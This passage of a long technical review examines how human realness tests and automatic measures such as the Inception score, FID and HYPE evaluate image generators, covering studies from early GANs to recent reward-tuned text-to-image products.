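Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception score in the same work as a cheap substitute for human raters. The score is high when Inception, a network that sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories, places each picture confidently in one category and uses many categories across the whole set. In a small experiment, they kept only the top 1% of generated pictures by this score, and the workers' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. The realness test therefore showed only an improvement, even though the filter discards 99% of the generator's output and the TV between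 the filtered and unfiltered pictures is 0.99.

Salimans and colleagues warned against training a generator directly on the Inception score, because it would learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that did this. The generator reached a score of about 900, while real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10 and the highest possible score is about 1,000. The score had been useful as a filter, but it became meaningless once a generator was trained on it. Developers later had the same problem with preference rewards.

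### One-second comparisons of colour

*Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) used a 2AFC test to evaluate programs that colour black-and-white photographs. Workers saw an original colour photograph and a recoloured copy for one second each, then clicked on the one they thought was fake. Each worker did ten practice pairs with feedback and then 40 test pairs without it. Both pictures had the same subject and shapes, so workers could identify the fake only by its colours. They mistook the best program's picture for the original in 32% of pairs, where perfect colouring would score 50%. They made the same mistake in 13% of pairs when the colours were copied from an unrelated photograph, so some errors probably came from the short viewing time or from inattention.

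Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their best program depart from the data. Most pixels in real photographs have weak colours, so they gave rare, strong colours extra weight in training. This raised the fooling rate from 25% to 32%, a difference of about two standard errors, although the colours became slightly less accurate when measured pixel by pixel. The extra weight may only have offset the program's tendency to produce dull, averaged colours. For some photographs, though, workers picked the original as the fake at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these originals had poor white balance and that the program gave the scenes a more typical look.

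Other researchers adopted the one-second test for colouring, as in *PixColor* (2017), and for turning maps into aerial photographs and back, as in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) and *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). For maps, the 2016 study paired real and generated pictures of different places, because the task would have been too easy otherwise. *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017) cautions that its fooling rates may differ "on an absolute scale" from those in earlier runs of the same procedure.

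In *Colorization Transformer* (2021), a program coloured each of 500 photographs three times, and five raters compared each version with the original. The best of the three runs fooled raters 42.3% of the time. Using the ratings to pick the best version of each photograph raised the rate to 62%, which the researchers took as a sign that people preferred the program's colours to the real ones. But if they used the same ratings for both picking and scoring, as the description suggests, luck could explain nearly all of the increase. With only five raters per version, the highest-scoring of three versions would average about 61% even if every version had the same 42.3% chance of fooling each rater. Showing the chosen versions to new raters would have settled the question.

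### HYPE with a time limit

By 2019, researchers were using many test designs, and nobody had shown that any of them gave repeatable results. Zhou and colleagues designed HYPE (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation) as a standard procedure, with a website where researchers could upload a generator and get a score. HYPE has a timed and an untimed version.

The timed version measures the shortest exposure that viewers need. A picture appears briefly after a countdown, followed by four noise patterns of 30 milliseconds each. These masks stop the viewer from processing the picture after it disappears. The viewer answers "real" or "fake" and immediately learns whether the answer was right.

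The first exposure lasts 500 ms. Correct answers shorten the exposure and wrong answers lengthen it, within a range of 100 to 1,000 ms. Each block has 150 pictures, half of them generated, and each viewer completes three blocks. The threshold for each block is its most frequent exposure time, and the viewer's result is the average of the three thresholds.

Psychologists call this procedure a staircase, and the sizes of its steps determine the accuracy at which it settles. Zhou and colleagues give steps of 10 ms up and 30 ms down, with a target of 75% correct. Under the simplest rule, which adjusts the exposure after every answer, these figures contradict each other. The exposure stops drifting when

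p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up)

where p is the proportion of correct answers. With the published steps, p is 25%. Even a viewer who guessed every time would lose 10 ms per picture on average and reach the 100 ms limit after about 40 pictures. A target of 75% needs the larger step upwards, so 30 ms up and 10 ms down.

The two step sizes may have been swapped in the text. But Zhou and colleagues call their method "3-up/1-down", which could mean either the ratio of the steps or another kind of staircase, in which the exposure changes only after several answers of the same kind. If the exposure became shorter only after three correct answers in a row, the published steps would settle at about 63% correct answers. Their description leaves unclear which rule the software followed.

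The average threshold for StyleGAN on CelebA-64, a set of small face pictures, was 439 ms, but viewers without a time limit could not distinguish the same generator's faces from real ones. Exposure time rose in steps of 30 ms and fell in steps of 10 ms, so viewers who guessed would have reached the 1,000 ms limit after about 50 pictures. Perhaps the timed viewers had learned to spot the fakes, since they judged 450 pictures with feedback and the untimed viewers judged only 100. The timed scores are safer for ranking generators than for estimating how long people need to tell real from generated pictures.

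### HYPE without a time limit

In the untimed version, each viewer judges 50 real and 50 generated pictures and can look at each for as long as they like. The pictures come at random from pools of 5,000 real images, taken from the generator's training data, and 5,000 generated ones. Thirty viewers judge each generator, and nobody judges more than one. The generator's score is the error rate over their 3,000 answers.

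The qualifying test consists of 100 pictures, half of them real and half generated, with equal numbers from several GANs. To pass, people must score at least 65% on both the real and the generated pictures. Zhou and colleagues calculated that someone guessing has about one chance in a thousand of getting 65 out of 100 right, and requiring 65% on each kind makes a lucky pass even less likely.

The qualifying test keeps out careless workers, but it also makes the score depend on which generators supply the test's fakes. If the fakes were all nearly perfect, hardly anyone would pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore say the 65% threshold may have to change with the generators. Scores from before and after such a change would not be strictly comparable.

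Candidates receive $1 for the qualifying test and 2 cents for each correct answer afterwards, or about $12 an hour. The timed version takes each viewer an hour and costs about $360 per generator, while the untimed version takes ten minutes and costs about $60. To choose the number of viewers, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 10 to 120 viewers from their data and checked how much the score varied. The width of the confidence interval started to level off at around 30 viewers.

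### What HYPE found

The main results of the untimed version are below. The d′ values are calculated from the published error rates for real and generated pictures. FID is an automatic measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Generator | Error rate | d′ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-64 (faces) | StyleGAN, truncated | 50.7% | 0.0 | 131.7 |
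| | ProGAN | 40.3% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| | BEGAN | 10.0% | 2.6 | 67.7 |
| | WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 3.7 | 43.6 |
| FFHQ (sharp faces) | StyleGAN, truncated | 27.6% | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| | StyleGAN | 19.0% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small objects) | StyleGAN, truncated | 23.3% | 1.5 | 62.9 |
| | ProGAN | 14.8% | 2.1 | 53.2 |
| | BEGAN | 14.5% | 2.1 | 96.2 |
| | WGAN-GP | 13.2% | 2.2 | 104.0 |

The untimed test clearly separated all four generators on CelebA-64, but on CIFAR-10 it separated only StyleGAN from the rest. The timed test ranked the six face generators in the same order, except that BEGAN and WGAN-GP both scored about the 100 ms limit. The untimed test can therefore distinguish between bad generators that the timed test cannot tell apart.

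The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to reconcile with those of Salimans and colleagues. Their workers had an error rate of 21.3% in 2016, which would rank their GAN above ProGAN, a later design with a rate of only 14.8% in HYPE. Generators are unlikely to have become worse. Much of the difference is probably because HYPE's viewers had passed a qualifying test.

Zhou and colleagues also tested StyleGAN at three stages of its training. The error rate rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then to 50.3%. A developer could run the same test on a generator at intervals during reward tuning, and a falling error rate would indicate that its pictures were becoming easier to spot as generated.

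For larger pictures of objects, they chose five categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and tested two GANs, SN-GAN and BigGAN. Earlier work had classed lemons, Samoyed dogs and libraries as easy to generate, and French horns and baseball players as hard. For BigGAN without truncation, viewers' error rates were around 20% in the easy categories, but only 6.9% for French horns and 2.2% for baseball players. SN-GAN did clearly worse than BigGAN in the easy categories. In the hard ones, viewers spotted nearly all the generated images from both GANs. A single score for a generator that makes many kinds of pictures can hide large differences between subjects.

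### Truncation trades variety for cleaner pictures

Truncation is an early example of a technique that makes a generator's pictures more appealing but less varied. Zhou and colleagues used a setting at which StyleGAN moves each face 30% of the way towards an average face in its internal coordinates.

On FFHQ, truncation made the generated faces harder to detect, raising the error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%. The lower bound on TV implied by these rates fell from 0.62 to 0.45, but FID, the automatic distance measure, tripled from 4.4 to 13.8.

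FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance. It uses the Inception network to describe each picture with 2,048 numbers, usually for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures, and then compares the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

The subscript r stands for real and g for generated. Each μ is the average description of a set, and each Σ is a table of how the numbers in those descriptions vary, individually and together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. FID is 0 if the averages and the variation match exactly. A generator that makes only typical faces has too little variation, which raises FID even if every face looks perfect.

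Truncated StyleGAN may resemble the half-spoiled generator in the theory, which became harder to detect even as it moved away from the data. FID does not measure TV and has its own problems, so these figures do not prove that the truncated faces were further from the data overall. But someone who used only the realness test would have chosen truncation without learning that it worsened FID.

Truncation brought no clear benefit on ImageNet. With BigGAN, it lowered the error rate for libraries from 22.9% to 17.4% and for lemons from 20.2% to 18.4%, and changed it by less than half a percentage point in the other three categories. None of these differences was statistically clear, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. FID was worse with truncation in four of the five categories. Perhaps many of BigGAN's faults, such as badly formed bodies,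 also occur near the centre of its range, where truncation cannot remove them.

### How far HYPE disagrees with FID

Zhou and colleagues concluded that FID does not predict human judgement well. Across the six face generators, the rank correlation between FID and the error rate was −0.03. If FID predicted human judgement perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because a better generator should have a lower FID and a higher error rate.

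This near-zero correlation depends on a single generator. StyleGAN on CelebA-64 has the highest error rate but also the worst FID, at 131.7. That FID is suspicious, because this generator is close to the real data by KID, another automatic distance based on the same network. Without this generator, the correlation for the remaining five is −0.80, which is fairly strong agreement, but five generators are too few to establish a relationship. The comparison also mixes two datasets whose FID values may not be comparable.

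The published figures seem to contain other errors. The KID values for CIFAR-10 are identical to those for CelebA-64, and so are the values of precision, another measure. The correlations of FID and precision with the CIFAR-10 error rates also seem to be swapped. According to the table, the correlation for FID should be −0.80, not the 0.60 given in the text. This correlation, too, is based on only four generators.

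On ImageNet, the correlation was weak, at −0.28. These figures combine five categories that differ greatly in difficulty. FID is also biased when calculated on small sets of pictures, and each category has only about 1,300 real photographs. The data from HYPE therefore do not show how closely FID follows human judgement, but the FFHQ result shows that the two can move in opposite directions when a developer changes one setting of one generator.

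### The reviewers' objections

One of the three reviewers who assessed the work of Zhou and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, supported publication but objected that the scores only rank generators. The reviewer thought neither a single score nor the difference between two scores was meaningful, because equal differences in score need not correspond to equal differences in visible realism.

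The published paper does not directly answer this objection, which is right about differences between scores. On CelebA-64, the error rates for WGAN-GP and BEGAN differ by 6.2 points and those for ProGAN and StyleGAN by 10.4 points, but in d′ the first difference is about twice the second. Even d′ measures how well people can separate two sets of pictures, not how realistic the pictures feel to them. But a single score does have meaning, contrary to the objection, because the scale has a fixed zero point at 50%.

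Two reviewers noted that HYPE does not measure variety, and one of them pointed to HUSE, which combines human ratings with the generator's own probabilities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest also reporting recall, an automatic measure that estimates how much of the range of real pictures the generator covers. They also think that viewers might notice some repetition across pictures. That is plausible for a generator that makes very similar faces, but each viewer sees only 50 of its pictures. The higher error rate for truncated StyleGAN also suggests that viewers either missed the loss of variety or found it less useful than visible faults.

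The same reviewer who raised the ranking problem asked whether knowing that half the pictures are real biases viewers. Zhou and colleagues tell viewers about the split deliberately. Workers talk in online forums, so some would find out anyway, and telling everyone gives them all the same information. Knowing the split probably also discourages viewers from answering "real" nearly every time. But it makes the test less like everyday life, where people don't know how many of the pictures they see are generated.

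### Diffusion models

HYPE's generators were all GANs. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test that included diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. They tested 41 generators with 1,036 people, who gave about 207,000 answers. To compare the generators fairly, they included only those trained solely on the dataset in question. This excludes the usual text-to-image products and any generator tuned on a preference reward.

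Stein and colleagues modified the untimed version of HYPE. Each participant had 40 practice pictures and then judged 100 real and 100 generated ones, with feedback after every answer. They argue that a test should measure the best people can do, and in preliminary trials they found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the test. They recruited people through Prolific, a platform for research studies, and allowed only desktop and laptop computers. They dropped the qualifying test because it mixed fakes from all the generators, which would make each generator's result depend on the others. Participants saw one picture at a time, so the task is a yes/no test, although the paper calls it "two alternative forced choice".

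Comparing each generator with real photographs also saves work. Stein and colleagues ran 41 experiments for 41 generators, and adding another would take only one more. Comparing every pair of generators directly would have taken 820 experiments.

Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. On FFHQ faces, they did about as well as GANs. FID predicted these results poorly, as the following selection shows.

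| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT, weak guidance | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| | DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |
| LSUN bedrooms | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| FFHQ | StyleNAT | GAN | 2.11 | 29.9% |
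| | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.26 | 16.0% |

For bedrooms, ADM and Projected GAN have nearly the same FID, but the human error rates for their images were 38.7% and 14.2%. This evidence against FID is much stronger than HYPE's because it covers many generators within each dataset and does not depend on a single outlier. On the three datasets with larger images, no common Inception-based measure correlated strongly with the human error rate.

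A lack of variety that people don't notice does not explain why FID penalises diffusion models. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set. A hundred copies of one picture score 1, and a hundred entirely different pictures score 100. Most diffusion models came closer to the variety of real ImageNet pictures than GigaGAN did, even though GigaGAN, a GAN, had a better FID than many of them.

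They also checked whether people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would put generators that produce varied images at a disadvantage. About 13 people had judged each real photograph, and they misjudged the rarer ones no more often than the others.

The main fault seems to lie with the Inception network. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced FID and found that the important regions in face pictures were usually not on the face. When they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million pictures without category labels, the resulting distance agreed much better with people's judgments. Another reason may be that most of the generators ran at settings chosen for the lowest FID, which makes a low FID weaker evidence of quality.

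How real a photograph looks in such a test depends partly on the fakes shown with it. The real photographs in every ImageNet experiment came from the same pool of 2,000, yet people took 14.5% of them for fakes when the other pictures came from StyleGAN-XL and 32.9% when they came from DiT with strong guidance. Researchers comparing two generators therefore can't test the photographs once and reuse the result.

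DiT with strong guidance is the closest parallel to truncation. Guidance moves each picture towards what is typical of its category, and stronger guidance gives cleaner pictures with less variety. Stein and colleagues ran DiT at its usual setting of 1.5 and at 4.0. The stronger setting raised the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, a difference of about two standard errors, and reduced variety within each category. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24. The distance based on DINOv2 also got worse, though the guided generator still scored very well on it.

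Guidance doesn't always have this effect. On ImageNet, it cut ADM's FID from 11.8 to 5.6, while the human error rate hardly changed, going from 26.6% to 24.8%. Guidance can at first bring a generator closer to the data by removing poor pictures, and move it further away only when the guidance is stronger.

The test's design made DiT's loss of variety especially hard to notice. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and each participant saw 100 generated pictures spread across them, so two pictures from the same category rarely appeared in one session. Someone who saw a single golden retriever could not know that the generator always drew it in much the same pose. A researcher could test for this by showing each participant 100 pictures from one category, with real photographs of that category mixed in.

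## Online quizzes and surveys with present-day generators

More recent studies test widely used text-to-image products, mostly through web quizzes open to anyone. Detection rates in these studies range from 54% to 85%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of pictures and the viewing conditions.

### Detection rates from 54% to 85%

The highest score, 85.2% correct, comes from a test of portraits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. They took 70 real faces from FFHQ, the set of Flickr photographs that HYPE also used, and gave each one to two image generators, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each generator wrote a prompt to recreate the photograph, then made a new portrait from that prompt. Each participant judged ten real and ten generated faces, one at a time and without a time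 limit.

StyleGAN did better than this in 2019. HYPE's viewers, who had passed a qualifying test, were right 81% of the time with StyleGAN's FFHQ faces, and 72% with truncation. One possible reason is that StyleGAN learned to imitate FFHQ itself, while GPT-4o and Imagen 3 are general products with a look of their own. Among participants on phones, those who said they relied on texture scored 4 points higher than those who did not, after adjusting for age, sex and other strategies. Those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Both cues fit the waxy "AI look". The difference from 2019 may also be because people have had six more years to get used to generated faces.

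*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported the lowest score, 54% correct, from 165 users who completed 233 sessions of 20 pictures each. The 120 pictures in the test were deliberately difficult. The real ones were random photographs of men and women from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, excluding obvious celebrities and poor-quality files. Pavão gave each photograph's caption to Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic results. Users called 56% of the real photographs real and recognized 52% of the fakes. Over almost 4,700 answers, 54% is slightly better than guessing, but accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different set of 120 could have given a noticeably different average.

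Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, avoided hand-picking. They collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a prompt describing each photograph, and six recent generators each made one picture from it. The 136 participants could answer "unsure", which they did 5% of the time. Of their other answers, 64.8% were correct, and they called 64.2% of the real photographs real. Detection rates varied widely between generators. Each rate below is the average of that 64.2% and the share of the generator's pictures that participants identified as generated.

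| Generator | Fakes caught | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 58% | 0.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 63% | 0.7 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 79% | 1.8 |

Participants called 48.5% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures synthetic but only 35.8% of the real photographs, a gap of more than three standard errors. They could therefore still tell the two apart, though only slightly. Tan and colleagues call human performance on the two strongest generators indistinguishable from chance because people caught about half of those generators' pictures. That figure covers only fakes, so it should be compared with the rate at which people called real photographs synthetic, not with 50%. The high rate at which people caught Hunyuan's pictures may be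 partly due to cropping, because Tan and colleagues removed the bottom 8% of those pictures, but not the others, to hide a watermark.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, randomly assigned 192 people to judge images of either everyday scenes or sensitive ones, such as wars, disasters and political events. The everyday group was right 69.2% of the time and the sensitive group 59.5%. Both groups recognised about 80% of the real photographs, but the everyday group caught 58% of the fakes and the sensitive group 40%.

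These averages include pictures that Li and colleagues deliberately degraded, and answers from both before and after a short training. Before training, the rates for undegraded pictures were 73% and 65%. Subject matter may not be the only reason for the gap. The everyday fakes in their dataset include pictures from much older generators, while the sensitive fakes all came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. The real sensitive pictures came from news and aid organisations.

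Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz had many more players. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. According to PC Gamer, the quiz had a bank of 350 real photographs and 700 generated pictures from products such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. If it drew from these at random, a player who always answered "generated" would have scored 67% on average. The 62% is therefore hard to interpret without separate rates for real and generated pictures.

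The researchers quoted in PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) thought 62% was probably an overestimate of people's current ability, because generators keep improving. Published scores, however, have not declined steadily. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognised 66.9% of real photographs and caught 55.8% of the fakes, an average of 61%. Kim and Kim's participants did much better with newer generators.

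Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 50 people on pictures from 27 generators. Ordinary users scored 76.9%, and computer-vision experts who did not specialise in detecting fakes scored 88.3%. The human test served mainly as a benchmark for a machine detector, and the paper describes it only briefly. It mentions more than 30,000 generated pictures, but not where any real photographs came from or how many pictures each person judged. If the scores cover only fakes, anyone could have reached 100% by answering "generated" every time. Some of the experts' 11-point lead could then come from a greater readiness to answer "generated" rather than a better ability to tell generated pictures from real ones.

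The table below covers the recent studies for which d′ can be calculated. Kim and Kim's separate rates are calculated from their overall accuracy and their results for each generator.

| Study | Real called real | Fakes caught | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão, hand-picked portraits | 56% | 52% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, legal evidence | 64% | 65% | 65% | 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues, sensitive scenes, undegraded | 84% | 46% | 65% | 0.9 |
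| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes, undegraded | 82% | 65% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Kim and Kim, FFHQ portraits | 86% | 85% | 85% | 2.1 |

### Why 54% and 69% do not rank two generators

Hand-picking alone could produce a difference as large as that between Pavão's 54% and the 69% for everyday scenes, so the difference doesn't establish that Midjourney v7 is more realistic than the generators Li and colleagues used.

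Suppose a generator's pictures, drawn at random, give a d′ of 1 and a detection rate of 69%. If someone makes two pictures for each prompt and keeps the more realistic one, the detection rate falls to 58%. With the best of three, it falls to 51%. These figures assume that the picker and the viewers agree about which pictures look real, and that the viewers do not change their cut-off. Viewers would not always agree with the picker, so the real effect would be smaller, but the same generator could still score 69% in one study and 54% in another, depending on how the pictures were chosen.

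The 69% also depends on the condition of the pictures, not just on the generators. Before training, the everyday group scored 73% on undegraded pictures and 59% on pictures that Li and colleagues had sent through messaging and social apps. The same generators made both sets, yet the 14-point difference is almost as large as the one between the two studies.

Comparisons within a study are much safer. In Kim and Kim's study, participants using phones identified 79.9% of GPT-4o's portraits and 88.3% of Imagen 3's as generated. The same people judged both generators' portraits in the same session, and both generators had copied the same photographs. GPT-4o's portraits were therefore harder to detect in this set-up, though different prompts might have changed the result.

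### What hand-picking hides

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, studied curation in a much larger experiment. They made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance, and mixed these with 149 real photographs. From about 750,000 judgements by 50,444 people, they found that human curation significantly affected how accurately people answered.

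A curated sample is reasonable for studying deception because, as Pavão points out, people who post generated portraits usually choose the most convincing ones too. But curation makes the sample a poor way to look for overoptimisation. Pavão discarded many candidates because they looked artificial or stylised, and ran Midjourney in its "raw" style with a low "stylize" setting, which tones down the generator's own look. If reward tuning had made nine out of ten portraits too glossy, this procedure could have removed all nine.

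Prompts can have a similar effect even when nobody picks the pictures. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe each photograph as documentary evidence, including flaws such as poor lighting and background clutter, so their generators received detailed instructions to make unpolished pictures. Someone who types "a dented car" may get a glossier picture that is easier to recognise as generated. To find out what a generator does by default, researchers would need to use ordinary prompts and draw the pictures at random, as HYPE did.

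### The choice of real photographs

The real photographs affect the results as much as the fakes do. Participants called about 86% of the real faces real in Kim and Kim's test, but only 56% of the real portraits in Pavão's. The fakes shown alongside them probably explain part of this difference, as in Stein and colleagues' experiments.

Results also vary by type of photograph within a single study. Tan and colleagues' participants wrongly called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic, compared with 27.5% of real photographs of defective products. But they also caught 71% of the fake receipts, compared with 65% of all fakes, so they were more suspicious of receipts whether real or fake. Across the ten categories, participants tended to miss fewer fakes where they rejected more real photographs, with a correlation of −0.60.

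When a test includes overoptimised generators, its results probably depend most on how polished the real photographs are. Tan and colleagues excluded professionally staged pictures, so a studio look would have stood out in their test. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's quiz used pictures from stock photo libraries, where a studio look is common. Even so, ITC.ua reports that Roca and colleagues found GAN pictures and partly altered photographs were good at fooling players because they resembled amateur photography, unlike the "studio" style of Midjourney and DALL-E 3. This suggests that ordinary viewers can treat a polished style as a sign that a picture is generated. The quiz did not compare these products with their base models, so it does not show that preference training caused the style.

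### Response bias

Tan and colleagues' participants and the sensitive-scenes group both scored 65% on undegraded pictures but made different mistakes. The first group made about as many mistakes on real photographs as on fakes. The second called 84% of the real photographs real but also called 54% of the fakes real, a bias of about 0.55 towards "real". This bias lowered the second group's score but not its d′, which is slightly higher than the first group's (0.9 compared with 0.8).

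Bias also exaggerates the difference between everyday and sensitive scenes in results for fakes alone. The everyday group caught 65% of the undegraded fakes and the sensitive group caught 46%, a gap of 19 points. The gap in the overall detection rate is 8 points, and it would be between 6 and 7 without bias in either group.

Bias needs to be measured directly because people can misjudge their own. Li and colleagues asked participants which answer they tended to choose when they could not decide. In the sensitive group, 89% said "AI-generated", as did 70% of the everyday group, yet both groups leaned towards "real" in the test itself. Li and colleagues interpret the survey answers as a crisis of trust in images, but their participants trusted the generated images more than those answers imply.

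### Viewing time and screens

Longer viewing seems to help in one study and hurt in another. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per picture on average. Their fast answers were close to random, and correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones only after about 15 seconds. In Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 72.0% in the fastest fifth of answers, which took a median of 12 seconds, to 60.6% in the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes.

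In both tests, viewers decided how long to look. Careful people may take longer and score higher, while difficult pictures make everyone slower and less accurate. Kim and Kim's participants spent only about three seconds on each generated portrait and had the highest accuracy of all, presumably because many of the fakes were obvious. None of these figures shows what would happen if the same person looked at the same picture for longer. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the display time at random, and found that it affected accuracy.

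Screen size may also affect scores. In Kim and Kim's study, people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones. But participants chose their own device, and relatively few older people used a computer. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or about 24 points over 40 years, so age could explain part of the difference. The same pictures could therefore produce very different scores in a quiz taken mostly by students and one taken mostly by people their grandparents' age.

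### Compression, training and feedback

Li and colleagues measured the effect of image quality directly. They sent pictures two to six times through services that compress images, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook. They also made "re-digitised" versions by scanning a printout or by photographing a printout, screen or projection. Each participant judged 20 real and 20 generated pictures in each condition on a standard 4K display, then saw two more example images and repeated the test. The table shows the average of the rates for real and generated pictures.

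| Scenes and round | Original | Sent through apps | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, before training | 73% | 59% | 63% |
| Everyday, after training | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| Sensitive, before training | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Sensitive, after training | 69% | 62% | 63% |

Before training, both kinds of degradation lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average. For sensitive scenes sent through apps, d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.1, so people could hardly tell real pictures from generated ones. They identified only 23% of these fakes. Compression destroys fine detail in both real and generated pictures, including texture that might reveal a fake.

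Compression probably hides some effects of reward tuning better than others. Waxy skin could disappear when an app compresses the picture, while oversaturated colours and repeated compositions should mostly survive. A researcher who collected a generator's pictures from social media might therefore miss the waxy skin but still find the other two.

Training appeared to help most with degraded pictures. Accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points for pictures sent through apps and by 9 to 15 points for re-digitised ones, but by only 3 to 4 points for originals. These gains may overstate what people learned from the examples, because Li and colleagues describe no control group that repeated the test without training. The second round also probably repeated the pictures from the first, since there were 240 test pictures in total and each of the two groups judged 120 per round. Familiarity with the pictures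 could therefore explain some of the improvement.

Practice without training seems to improve accuracy little. Tan and colleagues' participants were right 63.2% of the time on their first five pictures and 64.2% on their last five. Pavão's users averaged 53.3% in their first session, barely below the overall average of 53.8%.

It is less clear how much feedback helps people judge the output of current generators. Kim and Kim gave participants feedback only on four practice pictures, because feedback in the main test could have taught them what to look for. The score is therefore closer to what people can do without help, but the study does not show how much feedback would have raised it. Older evidence is mixed. Salimans and colleagues saw large changes when they told raters about their mistakes, while Stein and colleagues found no significant improvement between the two halves of a test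 with feedback. Feedback may help more when a generator repeats the same mistakes. If so, it would be especially useful for detecting output from an overoptimised generator with a recurring style.

### Group discussion on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Some submitters already know the answer and post an item as a challenge. After 12 hours, a program publishes the group's verdict and asks the submitter for the correct answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, found that the group's verdict matched the submitter's answer in 72.3% of 285 challenges.

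The group tended to answer "generated", unlike the participants Li and colleagues tested. It correctly identified 80% of the generated items but only 67% of the real ones. During the year of the study, the odds of calling a real item generated rose by about 16% per month. People who visit a forum about fakes expect to find them, and submitters may choose real items that look strange.

Single comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time. Taking a majority vote of these comments did not improve accuracy. On 157 posts where Elmas could compare this vote with the group's published verdict, the vote was right 64% of the time and the verdict 72%. The verdict drew on the whole discussion, so one member who found the original source could decide it. Only 4% of reasoned comments cited an outside source, compared with 21% of the program's summaries of discussions.

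The 8-point advantage therefore does not come only from people seeing the difference better. Finding the photographer's original post proves that a picture is real, but does not show how real it looks. To measure a generator, a group would have to discuss the pictures without searching for them. The group might still notice things that single viewers miss, particularly if its members compared many pictures from the same generator.

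### Video and speech

There is less evidence on current video and speech generators. The Reddit group was right about 75% of 44 videos and 72% of 179 photographs, a difference that could easily be chance. Videos do offer extra clues, and members looked for objects that changed between frames, unnatural movement and voices that did not match the picture. Members concluded that the item was generated in 74% of comments that mentioned sound, compared with 53% of all comments. A video generator could therefore produce convincing single frames and still fail when they are played as video. Speech has no visual clues, and Kamali and colleagues cite research in which listeners could not tell 20-second recordings of generated voices from real ones. Only two of the Reddit challenges in Elmas's data were audio clips, too few to show whether this holds there.

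## Comparisons of a generator before and after reward tuning

Quizzes test finished products, so they cannot show whether a waxy look came from preference tuning or from something earlier, such as the choice of training pictures. Researchers who develop tuning methods can separate these causes because they can compare the same generator before and after tuning. In one such study, raters found a tuned generator less realistic than its base model. In another, which used a machine judge, tuning appeared to make a generator more realistic.

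### FLUX.1-dev, rated by people

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that anyone can download, on the preference reward HPS to compare their own tuning method, SRPO, with three older ones. DanceGRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. ReFL and DRaFT-LV directly calculate how each number inside the generator should change to raise the reward, but only for the last denoising steps.

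Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators for each. Every picture received a grade of excellent, good, pass or fail. For realism, annotators took off one grade for each listed fault, such as deformed objects, oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, odd highlights along edges and overly simple textures. A picture with an obvious fault failed outright.

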